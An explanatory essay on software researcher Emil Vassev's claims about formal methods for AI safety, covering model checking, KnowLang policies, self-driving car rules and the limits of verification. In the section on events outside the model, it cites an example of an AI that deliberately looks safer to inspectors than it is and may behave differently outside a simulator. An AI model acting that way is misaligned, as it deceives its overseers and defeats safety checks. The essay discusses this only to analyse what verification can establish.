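# Emil Vassev on what formal methods can and cannot do for AI safety

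## Vassev's work and central claim

Emil Vassev is a software engineering researcher who worked at Lero, the Irish software research centre at the University of Limerick, on systems that change their own behaviour while they run. Such self-adaptive systems include spacecraft too far from Earth for an operator to steer, swarms of robots, and self-driving cars. Vassev argues that engineers can make them safer with formal methods, which are mathematical languages and tools for stating what a system must do and checking that it does so. He also argues that no such system can be 100% safe. Formal methods were developed for software that people wrote line by line, and it is disputed how much of their strength carries over to artificial intelligence.

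### Career and writings

Vassev took a master's degree (2005) and a doctorate (2008) in computer science at Concordia University in Montreal. During those years, he and Joey Paquet published the Autonomic System Specification Language (ASSL), according to the bibliography in dblp's *Emil Vassev*. An autonomic system configures, repairs, optimises and protects itself without an operator. Engineers use ASSL to specify a system's objectives, such as a level of performance, and the policies its parts follow to meet them, according to *Developing Autonomic Properties for Distributed Pattern-Recognition Systems with ASSL* (2011). ASSL's tools then turn any valid specification into the skeleton of a working Java program.

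Vassev went to Ireland on a postdoctoral fellowship to work with Aaron Quigley. At the time, Quigley mentioned a joint paper with Mike Hinchey, Lero's new research director, on specifying NASA swarm missions, and expected the collaboration to continue. Hinchey became Vassev's main co-author. Vassev also gained a patent through work with NASA. For the European Space Agency (ESA), he and Hinchey developed a method for working out what an autonomous spacecraft must be able to do when something threatens its original goals. Vassev (2013) presented it at an ESA event, with the BepiColombo mission to Mercury as the test case, and a book followed in 2014.

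Vassev also led Lero's part in ASCENS, a European Union project on large groups of interacting, self-aware components. Its three fields of application were robot swarms, cloud computing and electric mobility, according to CORDIS's official description, *Self-Awareness in Autonomic Systems*. The project produced KnowLang, a formal language that Vassev and Hinchey use to represent a self-adaptive system's knowledge. Lero reports that the European Commission gave this work its highest mark, "excellent". Lero also describes the applications as proof-of-concept studies and simulations, so the record contains no KnowLang system that has been in service for years.

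In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, interviewed Vassev about safety. The interview, MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, is the fullest account of Vassev's own views. In *Safe artificial intelligence and formal methods (position paper)* (2016), also written alone, Vassev expected AI to go beyond the intentions of its human inventors and proposed using formal methods to help make it safer. A year later Vassev and Hinchey reused much of the interview's wording in *Adaptation to the Unforeseen* (2017) and applied it to autonomous vehicles. Two later chapters are more about the machinery than the safety argument: *Toward Artificial Intelligence through Knowledge Representation for Awareness* (2018) and Hinchey and Vassev's *KnowLang* (2023), which sets out the language's formal semantics.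 Vassev appears to have published nothing on AI safety since. The argument therefore dates from 2014 to 2017 and does not cover large language models.

### A property and a check

A formal specification states required behaviour in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Vassev and Hinchey mention a fuel pump that stops by itself when the fuel system leaks, and a toy version of that pump shows how a specification works. The pump is either running or off, and there either is or isn't a leak, which gives four possible states. Initially, the pump is running and there is no leak. A leak may begin at any step. If the pump is running during a leak, the controller switches it off at the next step. It stays off until someone repairs the leak, and then starts again.

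The obvious requirement is that the pump never runs while there is a leak. This is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Model checking tests it by automatic search: a program starts from the initial state, follows every possible step and looks for a state that breaks the rule. Here it finds one at once. A leak begins while the pump is running, and for one step both facts hold. No controller that reacts to leaks could avoid this, so the fault lies in the requirement, and the engineers have to write down what they meant, for example that a pump running during a leak is off one step later. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, this reads

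G((running ∧ leak) → X ¬running)

where G means "in every reachable state" and X means "at the next step". The program now visits the three states that the pump can reach (it is never off without a leak), finds no violation and stops. For this model, that is a proof.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the pump always runs again after a leak. The pump property fails here because the model allows a leak to go unrepaired forever.

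Deductive verification uses logical inference, usually with a theorem prover. Vassev gives Isabelle as an example. Suppose the pump moves at most *r* litres a second and the controller stops it within *d* seconds of a leak. Then the pump moves at most *r* × *d* litres after the leak begins. At two litres a second and a delay of half a second, that is one litre. The proof takes one line and covers infinitely many values of *r* and *d*, which no search could check one by one.

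Both results hold only for the model, which does not include the possibility that the leak sensor fails silently. If a real pump's sensor failed this way, the pump would keep running during a leak, even though both proofs would still be valid.

### Intelligence as written-down knowledge

Vassev's idea of AI is roughly a much richer version of this pump. In the MIRI interview, he counts a machine as intelligent when it can turn data into information relevant to its context and draw conclusions from that information. To do this, it needs what he calls artificial awareness, which means monitoring its own parts and its surroundings, comparing them with set performance standards, and telling normal states from abnormal ones. Vassev and Hinchey later described adaptability as "automation through awareness", where self-adaptation is the automation that repairs an abnormal state.

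Much then depends on the knowledge with which the machine compares what it perceives. *Toward Artificial Intelligence through Knowledge Representation for Awareness* says that computers need this knowledge in well-founded structures such as rules, logical expressions and ontologies (organised vocabularies of the things in a domain and their relations). KnowLang is a language for building these structures. It has the predicates and quantifiers of ordinary logic, probabilities that stand for degrees of belief, and a reasoner that, as Hinchey and Vassev describe it, can infer adaptive behaviour from the stored knowledge. In the interview, Vassev says that one can regard knowledge representation as "a formal specification of the 'brain'" of an AI system. He adds that this model of the brain must be open-world to leave room for learning, which usually means that the machine treats anything unrecorded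 as unknown rather than false.

A trained neural network, by contrast, gets its behaviour from numerical weights, often billions of them, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the examples or earn the rewards. The weights are exact, and one could write out the whole network as a mathematical function. But that function would not specify what the network ought to compute, and it would contain no term that an engineer had put there to mean "hazard" or "safe distance". In Vassev's design, the machine reasons with the same text that the engineer reads, which is what makes it possible to check the brain.

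Vassev and Hinchey briefly discussed neural networks in 2017 and judged machine learning possible only "at a small scale". Even then, this was hard to reconcile with Vassev's own 2016 abstract, which begins with search engines that constantly learn from people's requests. The judgment is plainly wrong today. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that subsystems based on machine learning, such as those for perception, require different verification tools. Vassev's account applies much better to the hand-specified control layer that may surround such a subsystem than to the subsystem itself.

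### Two safety cultures

Muehlhauser began the interview by quoting a 2012 paper on NASA's swarm technology, in which Vassev and co-authors wrote that software developed with formal methods "tends to be more reliable". He then described two cultures among AI scientists. People in one stress that formal methods apply only to limited systems, and they advise developers to build a working system by the usual means and make it safe near the end. People in the other expect strong guarantees only from systems designed for safety from the ground up. Most machine learning researchers Muehlhauser had met belonged to the first culture, and people who work on safety-critical systems, such as Kathleen Fisher, belonged to the second.

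Vassev replied that both cultures have their niche, depending on how much safety matters in the system, and that he leans towards designing for safety from the start. He sees AI as a superior control mechanism that relies wholly on the functions of the system beneath it to detect hazards (conditions that may lead to an accident) and respond to them. If a fuel system has no leak sensor or way to stop the pump, even a clever controller cannot compensate. A designer who thinks about safety early includes those functions, which leaves the AI less restricted when things go wrong.

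This is a good argument, and it holds however the controller works, even if a neural network runs the pump. Vassev's reply is weaker on the other culture. He said that both sides lean towards formal methods and open-world models, although Muehlhauser had just characterised one side by its doubts about formal methods. A researcher who trains a network first and looks for its faults afterwards would hardly recognise the description. The two cultures disagree partly over whether anyone can write the specification at all, and Vassev assumes that someone can.

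### What formal methods add to testing

Muehlhauser then asked Vassev to suppose that a space probe with plenty of testing and no formal methods has a 70% chance of completing its mission. Would formal verification raise that to, say, 90%? Vassev first explained where the gain comes from, making his central claim that formal methods complement testing and do not replace it. They let engineers find safety flaws before the program is written. They improve the requirements, and so the design and code that follow. Software can also generate test cases automatically from a formal specification.

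The pump example shows all of this on a small scale. The model checker exposed an impossible requirement before there was any code to throw away. The corrected requirement makes it clear to the programmer that the delay matters. It can also be tested by starting a leak while the pump is running and checking whether the pump is off one step later.

Testing is still necessary because, as Vassev himself says, good formalisation depends mainly on the analytical skill of the people who do it, and they can make mistakes both in capturing a safety requirement and in implementing it. Generated tests help with implementation mistakes, since they compare the program with the specification. They help much less when the specification is wrong, because they leave out whatever it leaves out. No test derived from the toy model would involve a dead sensor, for example. Testing for that failure means going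 outside the specification, using real equipment or a simulator whose builders considered failures the specification omits.

Independent sources support the other half of the claim, that testing is not enough on its own. In *Safe AI for CPS*, a review of formal methods for computer-controlled physical machines, Fulton and Platzer consider it intractable to ensure the safety of modern autonomous systems by testing alone, and they credit formal verification with ruling out large classes of error at design time. MIRI (2014), in a post on AI safety engineering, quotes a similar assessment of unmanned systems: as their range of inputs and decisions grows, nobody can test every state, so a claim of safety means only that the system appears safe after a given amount of testing.

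### "Up to 99%"

Vassev eventually told Muehlhauser that his intuition was that the three benefits together may help to build a system "with up to 99% safety guarantee", depending on its complexity. The figure deserves no more weight than an intuition, because he did not derive it or say what it measures. It could be the chance that a mission ends without an accident, which is what Muehlhauser had asked about, or the share of hazards that the engineers have covered, or their confidence that the specification is right. A 99% chance of safety per mission would be excellent for a single probe to Mercury, but for a fleet of cars that makes a million trips a day, the same chance per trip would mean 10,000 unsafe trips daily.

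The question was also about the increase over testing alone, and "up to 99%" includes neither a starting point nor a lower bound. The number could hardly have come from experience either. Showing by trials alone, with 95% confidence, that a mission fails less than 1% of the time would take 299 missions in a row without a failure (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05), and nobody flies that many missions with the same spacecraft design.

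In 2017 Vassev and Hinchey repeated the passage almost word for word, including the three benefits and the appeal to intuition. They replaced the figure with a promise of "a considerably higher safe autonomy". They did not explain the change, but the later wording is the one to cite.

Both texts also contain a stronger claim, that formal methods "can only add" to safety. Vassev reasons that even if testing caught every flaw that verification can catch, formalisation would still produce better requirements and tests. Other things being equal, the claim is hard to deny, since an additional check does not remove existing ones.

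Other things are seldom equal on a real project. Lero itself attributes the slow spread of formal methods to the engineering skill and expert knowledge they demand, and a team with a fixed budget must spend hours on them that it could have spent on testing. If formalisation takes 400 of 1,000 hours, it adds to safety only when it prevents more harm than another 400 hours of testing would have. Neither the interview nor the 2017 paper makes this comparison. Muehlhauser had also pointed out that engineers must design a system differently to make it verifiable at all, so the choice is often between two different systems.

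False confidence is harder to quantify. A team that has a proof about the pump may skip the afternoon it had set aside for pulling out sensor cables, or its managers may give the system more to do. The assessment that MIRI quotes includes a 2010 US Air Force finding that the lack of suitable verification methods prevents all but fairly low levels of autonomy from being certified. Better methods would lift that restriction, but running more autonomous systems in riskier places could then offset some of the safety gained on each system. Vassev's qualification, "when properly used", excludes the careless team, but it also limits the claim to teams that use formal methods well. Only data from actual projects could establish how many do.

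## How goals and constraints are specified

In the pump example, someone had already recognised that a leak is dangerous and had given the pump a sensor and an off switch. On a real system, these steps are much of the work. Vassev's approach starts with hazards described in ordinary language and ends with rules that a machine applies while it runs.

### From hazards to self-* objectives

In the MIRI interview, Vassev describes a four-stage process. First, engineers identify the system's hazards. They then analyse the causes, recording every combination or sequence of events that could lead from a safe state to an accident. Next, they work out which capabilities the system needs to pursue its goals and stay safe. Finally, they derive requirements that either prevent the hazards or limit the harm from an accident. Vassev expresses these requirements as self-* objectives, such as self-healing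 or self-protection, which are goals that a system pursues by adapting itself.

For the pump, the hazard is a fuel leak. The analysis might trace it to a cracked seal. The capabilities are the leak sensor and the off switch, and the objective is to stop the pump when fuel leaks. A mistake early in the process carries through to the end. For example, the toy model left out the possibility that the sensor fails silently, which belongs in the analysis of causes. Engineers who miss it there have no reason to ask for a second sensor, and they won't write an objective for the case where two sensors disagree.

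In *Autonomy Requirements Engineering*, Vassev and Hinchey (2013) specify requirements for spacecraft by starting from the mission's goals and noting in plain language who or what takes part in each one. They then go through a generic checklist for autonomous systems, adjusted to the type of mission. It covers the self-* objectives (such as self-protection) that might support a goal, what the system must know and monitor, and which disturbances it must withstand. For example, one goal of the BepiColombo mission is to place two orbiters around Mercury, where strong solar radiation could damage them. The resulting self-protection objectives are to shade or switch off the electronics and instruments, or to use the engines to move away from the radiation.

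Constraints can produce objectives too. Vassev (2015), in *Requirements Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems with ARE and KnowLang*, applies the method to a cloud computing platform whose service agreements may limit how much processor power an application uses. This limit leads to the objective that a machine should slow down any application it runs that exceeds its share. The method specifies what the system should do but not how, so programmers still have to write and test the code that slows the application down.

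A checklist makes a team less likely to forget a whole category, such as communication losses, but it helps much less with a hazard that fits no category. Neither paper compares the hazards it covers with those another method would have found, so it is hard to say how much the checklist adds to an experienced team's judgment.

### States, goals, situations and policies

Engineers then write the objectives in KnowLang. Its basic unit is the state, an expression about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. In the BepiColombo specification, an orbiter is in the high-irradiation state when the outside radiation reading exceeds 50. A goal is a transition to a desired state, sometimes from a particular starting state. A situation consists of a state, the actions that led to it, the actions now possible and, optionally, the events that occurred on the way.

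A policy ties these together. Hinchey and Vassev define it as a tuple, which in plain notation is

policy = ⟨goal, situations, [relations], conditions, actions, map(conditions, actions, [probabilities])⟩

where square brackets mark optional parts. The situations trigger the policy, and the map links each condition to the actions that the system takes when the condition holds. The relations connect situations to policies. They can carry probabilities of their own, for use when several policies could handle the same situation.

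The 2013 policy for protecting an orbiter from radiation has four entries in its map:

| Solar radiation reading | Actions | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 90 | Shade the instruments and turn off the electronics | None given |
| 90 or more | Move the spacecraft up | 0.5 |
| 90 or more | Move the spacecraft down | 0.4 |
| 90 or more | A sequence composed by the reasoner | 0.1 |

For the last entry, the reasoner uses past experience to estimate which sequence of actions will earn the highest total reward. It can combine only actions that the engineers have already defined.

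The 0.5 is the designer's initial preference for moving up, not a claim that moving up works half the time. The reasoner begins with the option that has the highest number. After each execution it recomputes the numbers from the results, which Vassev and Hinchey describe as reinforcement learning. Their simplest example is a robot that carries items from A to B and tries the shorter of two routes first. When something blocks that route, the robot turns back and takes the other. If this keeps happening, it begins to try the longer route first.

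The radiation policy also shows how a formal specification can miss its author's intention. Its goal requires that the orbiter no longer be in high irradiation. Shading the instruments, the first action in the table, protects them but does not change the radiation outside, so it cannot achieve that goal. Presumably the goal should have been that the instruments are safe. Elsewhere in the same specification, the chemical propulsion module counts as started if its last action was to stop, and as stopped if its last action was to start. These specifications are samples in a conference paper and were never used in flight. Still, the errors support Vassev's own warning that people make mistakes when they capture requirements. The exact notation makes such mistakes easier to find when someone checks the specification.

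### A flat tyre at a crosswalk

In *Modeling Self-adaptation* (2018), Vassev applies the same method to a self-driving car that has a flat tyre and is approaching a crosswalk. The situation holds when the car enters a stretch of its route close to the crosswalk. It triggers a policy whose goal is to pass the crosswalk safely, and the policy offers several sequences of actions. The designer gives a probability of 0.5 to the sequence "prevent speeding, turn the steering wheel right, stop the car". The same three actions in the order "turn right, stop, prevent speeding" start with the lowest probability, 0.2.

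Vassev tested the model on an early version of a simulation test bed at Lero, where a host program ran the KnowLang reasoner. Testers used a command line to simulate the approach to the crosswalk and the flat tyre, then gave the reasoner feedback on the results of its actions. Other simulated conditions included rain, snow and ice. By the end, the sequence that started at 0.2 had become the first choice for a flat tyre, and Vassev calls it the safest.

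The test shows that the reasoner changes its preference in response to feedback. It is much weaker evidence that the new order is safer, because that depends on where the feedback came from. Vassev does not explain how the testers judged an outcome safe or unsafe, and reports no number of trials, stopping distances or road test. The new order is also odd, because the car turns before anything has limited its speed and prevents speeding only after it has stopped, when this seems to achieve nothing. In a country that drives on the right, turning right also takes the car towards the kerb, where people wait to cross.

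The important result for safety is that learning changed which sequence the car does first. An engineer who had verified only the 0.5 sequence would have missed the one the car now does first. The specification fixes the available actions, but learning changes the choice among them. A guarantee must therefore cover every sequence the policy permits, under every condition in which the policy can run. Three actions, each used once, can be ordered in six ways, which makes 24 cases across dry, wet, snowy and icy roads. That number is manageable, but if the reasoner may compose its own sequences from ten defined actions, with repeats allowed, there are 1,000 sequences of length three for each road condition.

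In KnowLang, engineers can write constraints as well as policies, and a constraint can forbid particular actions. If one forbade the car to turn right while a person stood on that side, and the software enforced it, that protection would hold whichever sequence the reasoner preferred. The engineers would then have to prove one property of the enforcement code and nothing about the preferences.

Learning this way on the road is also risky because the reasoner moves away from a sequence after it has failed to achieve its goal. When the robot with two routes fails, it has to take a detour, but a car that fails to pass a crosswalk safely may hit someone. Such learning belongs in a simulator, at least until the constraints are strong enough to make every remaining option tolerable.

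### A fixed range of adaptation

In 2017 Vassev and Hinchey proposed a general limit of this kind. Engineers would establish a range of adaptation within which certain properties, such as safety, always hold. The system could adapt inside that range, but it could not carry out an unforeseen adaptation that might weaken one of those properties unless a human first changed the range.

For the crosswalk car, the fixed part should include the situations that trigger a policy as well as actions such as accelerating on a flat tyre. Hinchey and Vassev allow the system itself to add or remove these triggers. A car that removed "flat tyre near a crosswalk" from its list would never run the policy again, so the policy would never fail.

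The 2017 paper describes a similar danger. An AI system that adapts its own hazard identification may stop detecting some hazards because they no longer count as hazards under its new criteria. Vassev and Hinchey give the example of a spam filter. A user reads some messages and then deletes them to keep the mailbox tidy, and the filter learns to treat such messages as spam and blocks later ones. The filter's actions stay the same and only its criteria change. A range of adaptation that fixed what a car may do but let it revise its criteria for danger would have the same weakness.

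Vassev and Hinchey also want engineers to introduce autonomy in steps, from none through partial and controlled to full, starting in less risky domains. They expect this to help with legal change too, which they think will happen only if autonomous systems prove better than human operators. The advice is sensible, but evidence from one step does not always carry over to the next. For example, ten thousand accident-free hours with robot lawnmowers are little evidence that a car can handle crosswalks safely. Evidence carries over better when little changes between steps, such as when the same car drives the same streets with less human supervision.

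### From "never injure a pedestrian" to 20 mph

Muehlhauser presumed that nobody was close to writing a formal requirement that captures the intuitive meaning of "never injure a pedestrian", and asked Vassev what engineers could formalise instead. Vassev proposed identifying all the critical situations in which the car is close to pedestrians, describing each as a state of the car and its environment, and specifying how the car should behave in it. For example, if the car is in working order and passing a school, it slows to 20 mph.

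To check such a rule, engineers have to replace "close" with a number. With 100 metres as an arbitrary choice, the school half of the rule becomes

G(distance to school < 100 m → speed ≤ 20 mph)

where G again means "in every reachable state". A program can now test a model of the car against the rule, and the rule turns out to demand more than it seems to. A car doing 30 mph must already have slowed down when it reaches the 100-metre line. With gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared, it has to begin about 25 metres earlier. If it learns of the school only at the line, no controller can comply.

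Making the rule this precise means it is no longer about injuries. At 20 mph a car covers almost nine metres a second. With a half-second delay and hard braking, it needs about ten metres to stop. If a child runs out five metres ahead, the car can obey the rule and still hit the child. The rule also forbids driving at 25 mph past an empty school on a Sunday, which would injure nobody.

In Vassev's full wording, the rule applies near "children or a school". The car can locate a school on its map, but it must recognise children with cameras or other sensors, so that part of the rule can be only as reliable as the recognition software. The proof would take as given the software's output on whether a child was present.

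Another of Vassev's rules shows that a requirement can be easy to check and still be a poor one. The rule is that the car turns off its engine if the brakes malfunction near pedestrians. But a car with bad brakes keeps rolling when the engine stops, and in many cars the driver or the computer also loses power assistance for the steering. A proof that the controller always obeys this rule would therefore not show that pedestrians are safe.

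Good sources of rules reduce the risk of such errors, and Vassev recommends safety standards. *Formalizing traffic rules for uncontrolled intersections* (Karimi and Duggirala, 2020) uses California's driver handbook as its working example, and Vassev's 2018 list of critical situations also includes uncontrolled intersections. Human drivers follow the handbook's rules, so a car that obeys them is easier to predict. But the handbook is written for people who already know what a pedestrian is and can fill gaps with common sense. Each rule that engineers add covers another part of "never injure a pedestrian", but proving that a car obeys all of them would still not prove that it will never injure a pedestrian.

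### What resists formalisation

Vassev's general test is that engineers can formalise basically every property they can measure, quantify or describe as a function. He then names several kinds of requirement that he considers difficult or impossible to formalise.

Soft goals are goals without a clear-cut condition for success, such as being robust to communication losses. A system meets them to varying degrees, and engineers look for a solution that is good enough. Vassev told Muehlhauser that such properties are often impossible to formalise for verification. His own requirements work offers a partial workaround, which is to set the desired degree of satisfaction in advance. In the cloud specification, for example, a machine counts as overloaded when it uses more than 95% of its processor, memory or storage. Like the 20 mph rule, this threshold is a substitute for the goal that a program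 can check. The cutoff is artificial, since 94% is acceptable and 96% is not, though users may notice no difference.

Vassev also lists ethics, feelings and cultural differences, and says that current formal approaches cannot express something like emotional bias as a meaningful system state. This may be right about feelings, but an ethical requirement need not describe a feeling. For example, one requirement might be that a car must brake for pedestrians in the same way whatever their skin colour. Engineers can state this exactly by requiring the car to brake identically in any two runs that differ only in the pedestrian's skin colour, although checking it against real cameras would be hard.

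A general instruction to act ethically is harder to specify, because people disagree about what it requires and any finite list of rules will leave out cases. Cultural principles raise a similar difficulty. For example, drivers in different cities have different ideas of how small a gap in traffic they may pull into. An engineer could easily enter a number for each city, but someone would have to choose the numbers, and a better formal language would not settle whose idea of good driving should prevail.

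Vassev's remark about liveness properties is mistaken as it stands. He gives them as an example of uncertainty that is "not that easy to formalize", and he and Hinchey repeated this in 2017. Temporal logic states them routinely. With F for "eventually", the requirement that the pump always runs again is

G F running

and the common pattern G(request → F response) requires that every request eventually gets a response. Earlier in the same answer, Vassev himself says that verification techniques check safety and liveness properties. KnowLang's goals even have a similar shape. One of them takes a route from high traffic to low traffic, and the corresponding liveness property is G(high traffic → F low traffic).

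Liveness properties have practical drawbacks. Proving one often requires an assumption about the surroundings, such as that someone eventually repairs every leak. They also set no deadline, so a car that eventually stops may do so only after driving through the crosswalk. Engineers usually want the car to stop within a set time, such as three seconds. That deadline makes the requirement a safety property, because a car that hasn't stopped after three seconds has already violated it.

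Vassev was probably thinking of the fuzzy logic and "degrees of truth" he turns to in his next sentence. In fuzzy logic, the statement that a road is slippery can be true to degree 0.7. This is partial satisfaction, whereas a 70% chance that the road is icy is uncertainty about a plain fact. Both make it harder to verify safety and liveness properties. For example, "stop within three seconds" is a safety property, but it is hard to guarantee on a road that may be icy.

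## What can be verified when a system learns and its environment is open

Engineers can check a requirement such as "stop within three seconds" in four ways that Vassev discusses. Each gives a different kind of evidence:

| Method | What a successful check establishes | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive verification | The property follows from the stated assumptions, even for infinitely many states | Complex proofs usually need skilled people to guide them |
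| Model checking | The property holds in every reachable state of the model | There may be too many states to search |
| Probabilistic model checking | The property holds in the model with a stated probability | Someone has to supply the probabilities, and the number of states still grows |
| Simulation | The simulated runs did not violate the property | Other runs may |

In the MIRI interview, Vassev prefers deductive guarantees to probabilistic ones because they give more confidence. But he thinks deductive guarantees are possible only for simple properties, and that probabilistic ones can add some confidence where deductive ones are not possible. He would use each kind for the properties it suits and combine the results.

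Vassev describes probabilistic guarantees as verification "with some degree of uncertainty" that needs no complete proof. This description fits simulation, where the next run could overturn the result. But probabilistic model checking covers the whole model and calculates the probability, so the uncertainty is about what the system will do and whether the model's numbers are right.

Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, give a medical example. Their software analyses a patient's data and then changes the drug, raises an alarm or does nothing. The chance that an analysis is followed by a failed alarm must be at most 0.005. The analysis fails 0.15% of the time, 12% of successful analyses lead to an alarm, and the alarm service fails 4% of the time, so the chance is

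(1 − 0.0015) × 0.12 × 0.04 ≈ 0.0048

and the system passes. If the alarm service's failure rate rises to 4.2%, the result is about 0.00503 and the system no longer passes. Calinescu and colleagues therefore want the software to keep measuring the failure rates while it runs, repeat the calculation, and switch to another alarm service when necessary. They report acceptable overheads for small and medium-sized systems and say that larger ones need faster algorithms. Vassev's suggestion that probabilistic guarantees can cope with more states is therefore doubtful.

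Vassev is less consistent about simulation. In 2014 he doubted that statistical evidence would be enough for systems based on fuzzy logic. He and Hinchey repeated the doubt in 2017, then recommended simulation as a way to gather enough statistical evidence. Simulation makes it easy to collect the hundreds or thousands of trials that real missions cannot provide. But the results apply to real roads only if ice, rain and careless pedestrians are as common in the simulator as they are on those roads, and matching those frequencies is much harder than running the trials.

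### State explosion and abstraction

The number of joint states can grow exponentially with the number of processes, which is called state explosion. Ten processes with ten states each have up to 10¹⁰ joint states, and a program that checks a million states a second can check them all in less than three hours. Twenty such processes have up to 10²⁰ joint states, and checking that many would take the same program more than three million years.

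Vassev concludes that model checking is efficient only for small, finite state spaces. He wants more work on symbolic model checking, which represents large sets of states with formulas instead of visiting them one by one. His conclusion is too strong, since researchers reported symbolic checks of circuit designs with more than 10²⁰ states as early as 1990. But those designs were very regular, unlike the behavior of a car in traffic.

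Vassev regards abstraction, which merges states that need not be distinguished, as the most efficient solution. If two states per process are enough to check the property, ten processes have at most 1,024 joint states. For the school-zone rule, a model might represent the car's speed only as "at most 20 mph" or "over 20 mph".

In this model, 21 mph and 90 mph are now in the same upper group. A car that brakes from 90 mph is still over 20 mph a moment later, so the model must allow a braking car to stay in that group. The model checker will then find a run in which the car brakes forever without slowing to 20 mph. No real car with working brakes on a dry road does this, and engineers can remove the false alarm by splitting the upper group into narrower speed ranges.

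Vassev warns that a model can become too coarse to represent the system adequately, but the effect on a proof also depends on whether the model adds behaviours or omits them. If the coarse model keeps every behaviour of the detailed one and adds some impossible ones, a safety property proved for it also holds for the detailed model, though checking it may produce false alarms. If it omits a real behaviour, such as the wheels locking on ice, the proof may be valid for the model even though the car is unsafe.

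### What undecidability rules out

Vassev told Muehlhauser that deductive guarantees are possible only for simple safety properties, because a complete proof "often unavoidably does not terminate". He attributes this to first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", being only semi-decidable. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but it may run forever if none does, and no program can tell the two cases apart for every statement.

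This rules out a general automatic procedure, but a proof about a particular system may still be possible. Similarly, no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop, but a program that counts to ten and quits clearly will. The one-line proof about the fuel pump is another example. More complex properties usually take more work, because people have to supply intermediate steps that an automatic search would not find in a reasonable time. That extra work is a good reason to expect fewer deductive guarantees for complex systems, but it does not make them impossible.

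Some proofs cover adaptive systems too. Tiwari (2010), in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, verified a method for flying an aircraft in adverse conditions, in which the controller adjusts its own parameters to make the aircraft respond like a reference model. Tiwari wrote the assumptions and guarantees as templates, which are formulas with some numbers left blank. A tool then checked whether some choice of numbers made the guarantee hold in every case covered. Such questions about polynomials and real numbers are decidable, although computing the answer can take very long. Vassev recommends more work on decidable logics. The controller adapts according to known equations, which made the verification easier, but a system that learns from arbitrary experience may not have such equations.

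Vassev's example does not support his claim. He says engineers could supply all the rules for a self-driving car, such as the 20 mph limit near schools, and still not get a complete proof, because some premises may "lead to resolution refutation". Resolution is a proof method that adds the opposite of the desired conclusion to the premises and looks for a contradiction. That contradiction is the refutation, and finding it means the proof has succeeded. In ordinary logic, extra premises also cannot undo a proof.

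If the premises contradict each other, anything can be proved from them, including that the car is safe. This happens, for example, if one rule sets a maximum speed of 20 mph and another sets a minimum of 40 mph on the same stretch of road. Engineers should check for such contradictions, but this is a separate problem from whether proofs terminate.

### Events outside the model

A more serious limit is that a model may leave out things that happen in practice. Vassev and Hinchey point out that engineers can list the unusual behaviours a system should handle but cannot be sure the list is complete, since there may be almost infinitely many situations. Where possible, Vassev and Hinchey would restrict adaptation to settings where engineers can capture or at least classify all the behaviours, such as a home with a few sensors or a smart train.

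They also write that unforeseen behaviour "cannot be model-checked". Vassev repeated this in 2018 and said that nondeterminism leads to such behaviour. But model checkers routinely handle nondeterministic models, which allow more than one next step. In the pump model, a leak may or may not begin at any step, and the search follows both possibilities. The proof covers leaks from causes that nobody has thought of, because the model does not include causes. It does not cover a silent sensor failure unless someone adds that failure to the model, even if the engineers foresaw it.

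A proof therefore covers an event only if the model allows it, so broad assumptions help. If engineers prove that a car stops for anything its sensors detect at least 30 metres ahead, the proof covers unexpected obstacles such as sofas and horses. But the more a model allows, the fewer properties hold. If the pump's only leak sensor may fail at any time, nobody can prove that the pump stops after a leak.

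Vassev and Hinchey propose a similar remedy for changing environments such as space and the ocean. Engineers group known behaviours into classes. The system finds the class closest to the behaviour it needs and picks a behaviour from it, using probabilities if it cannot identify the right one exactly. Engineers therefore don't have to write a separate rule for every object that might lie in the road. The method fails when a new event resembles the wrong class. For example, a car might stop on a level crossing because it mistakes a drifting plastic bag for a solid obstacle.

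Some behaviours may not fit any of the engineers' classes. In its 2014 post on AI safety engineering, MIRI gave the example of an AI that acts to look safer to human inspectors than it is, because passing the inspection serves its goals. Engineers who classify behaviour by its visible effects would count this as normal operation. Simulation would not necessarily expose it either, since the AI might behave differently outside the simulator.

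Proofs can also lose their value when a system revises its own hazard criteria. Vassev and Hinchey's spam filter learned to block messages that its user wanted. Suppose that engineers had proved that it always blocks what it classes as spam and delivers everything else. The proof would still be valid after the filter had learned the wrong lesson. A similar property for a car might be

G(hazard detected → F hazard handled)

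A car that has stopped detecting hazards satisfies this formula, because it never has anything to handle. Engineers can avoid the problem by basing the property on something that learning cannot change, such as the distance to an object measured by a separate radar.

Vassev and Hinchey also consider such revision legitimate when a safety property is no longer needed because its hazard has gone for good. But when a system stops detecting a hazard, its own detector cannot confirm that the hazard has gone. A person or an independent sensor would have to do that.

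### Adaptive Behavior Verification

Vassev's most ambitious response to these limits is joint work. In *Verification of adaptive systems* (2012), Pullum, Cui and four colleagues, including Vassev and Hinchey, judged existing methods inadequate for adaptive systems because such systems are nondeterministic and have very large state spaces. They proposed a combination of techniques instead. The other five presented the same combination without Vassev in *The AdaptiV approach to verification of adaptive systems* (Rouff, Buskens and colleagues, 2012). In *Stability Analysis for Adaptive Behavior* (2018), Vassev and Hinchey called the combination Adaptive Behavior Verification and credited it to their own 2014 book.

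The approach begins with a stability analysis that divides a model of the system into stable and unstable components. Engineers check the stable components with traditional methods such as model checking. For each unstable component, they reduce the state space and then run large-scale simulations on high-performance computers to gather statistical evidence. Compositional verification combines the results for all the components. Once the system is running, operational monitors detect and correct undesired unstable behaviour.

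Compositional verification, which checks components separately, can save a lot of work. For ten components with ten states each, engineers check 100 states instead of up to ten billion combinations. But separate checks miss interactions between components. A car's steering and brakes may each be safe alone, yet braking hard in a bend can require more grip than the tyres have.

Vassev and Hinchey therefore use invariants, conditions that must always hold. Behaviour invariants approximate a component's safe states, and interaction invariants cover the states in which components interact. In the interview, Vassev also lists invariants for goals and resources. The list of invariants may be incomplete too, because someone still has to notice how components affect each other, for example that steering and braking share the tyres' grip.

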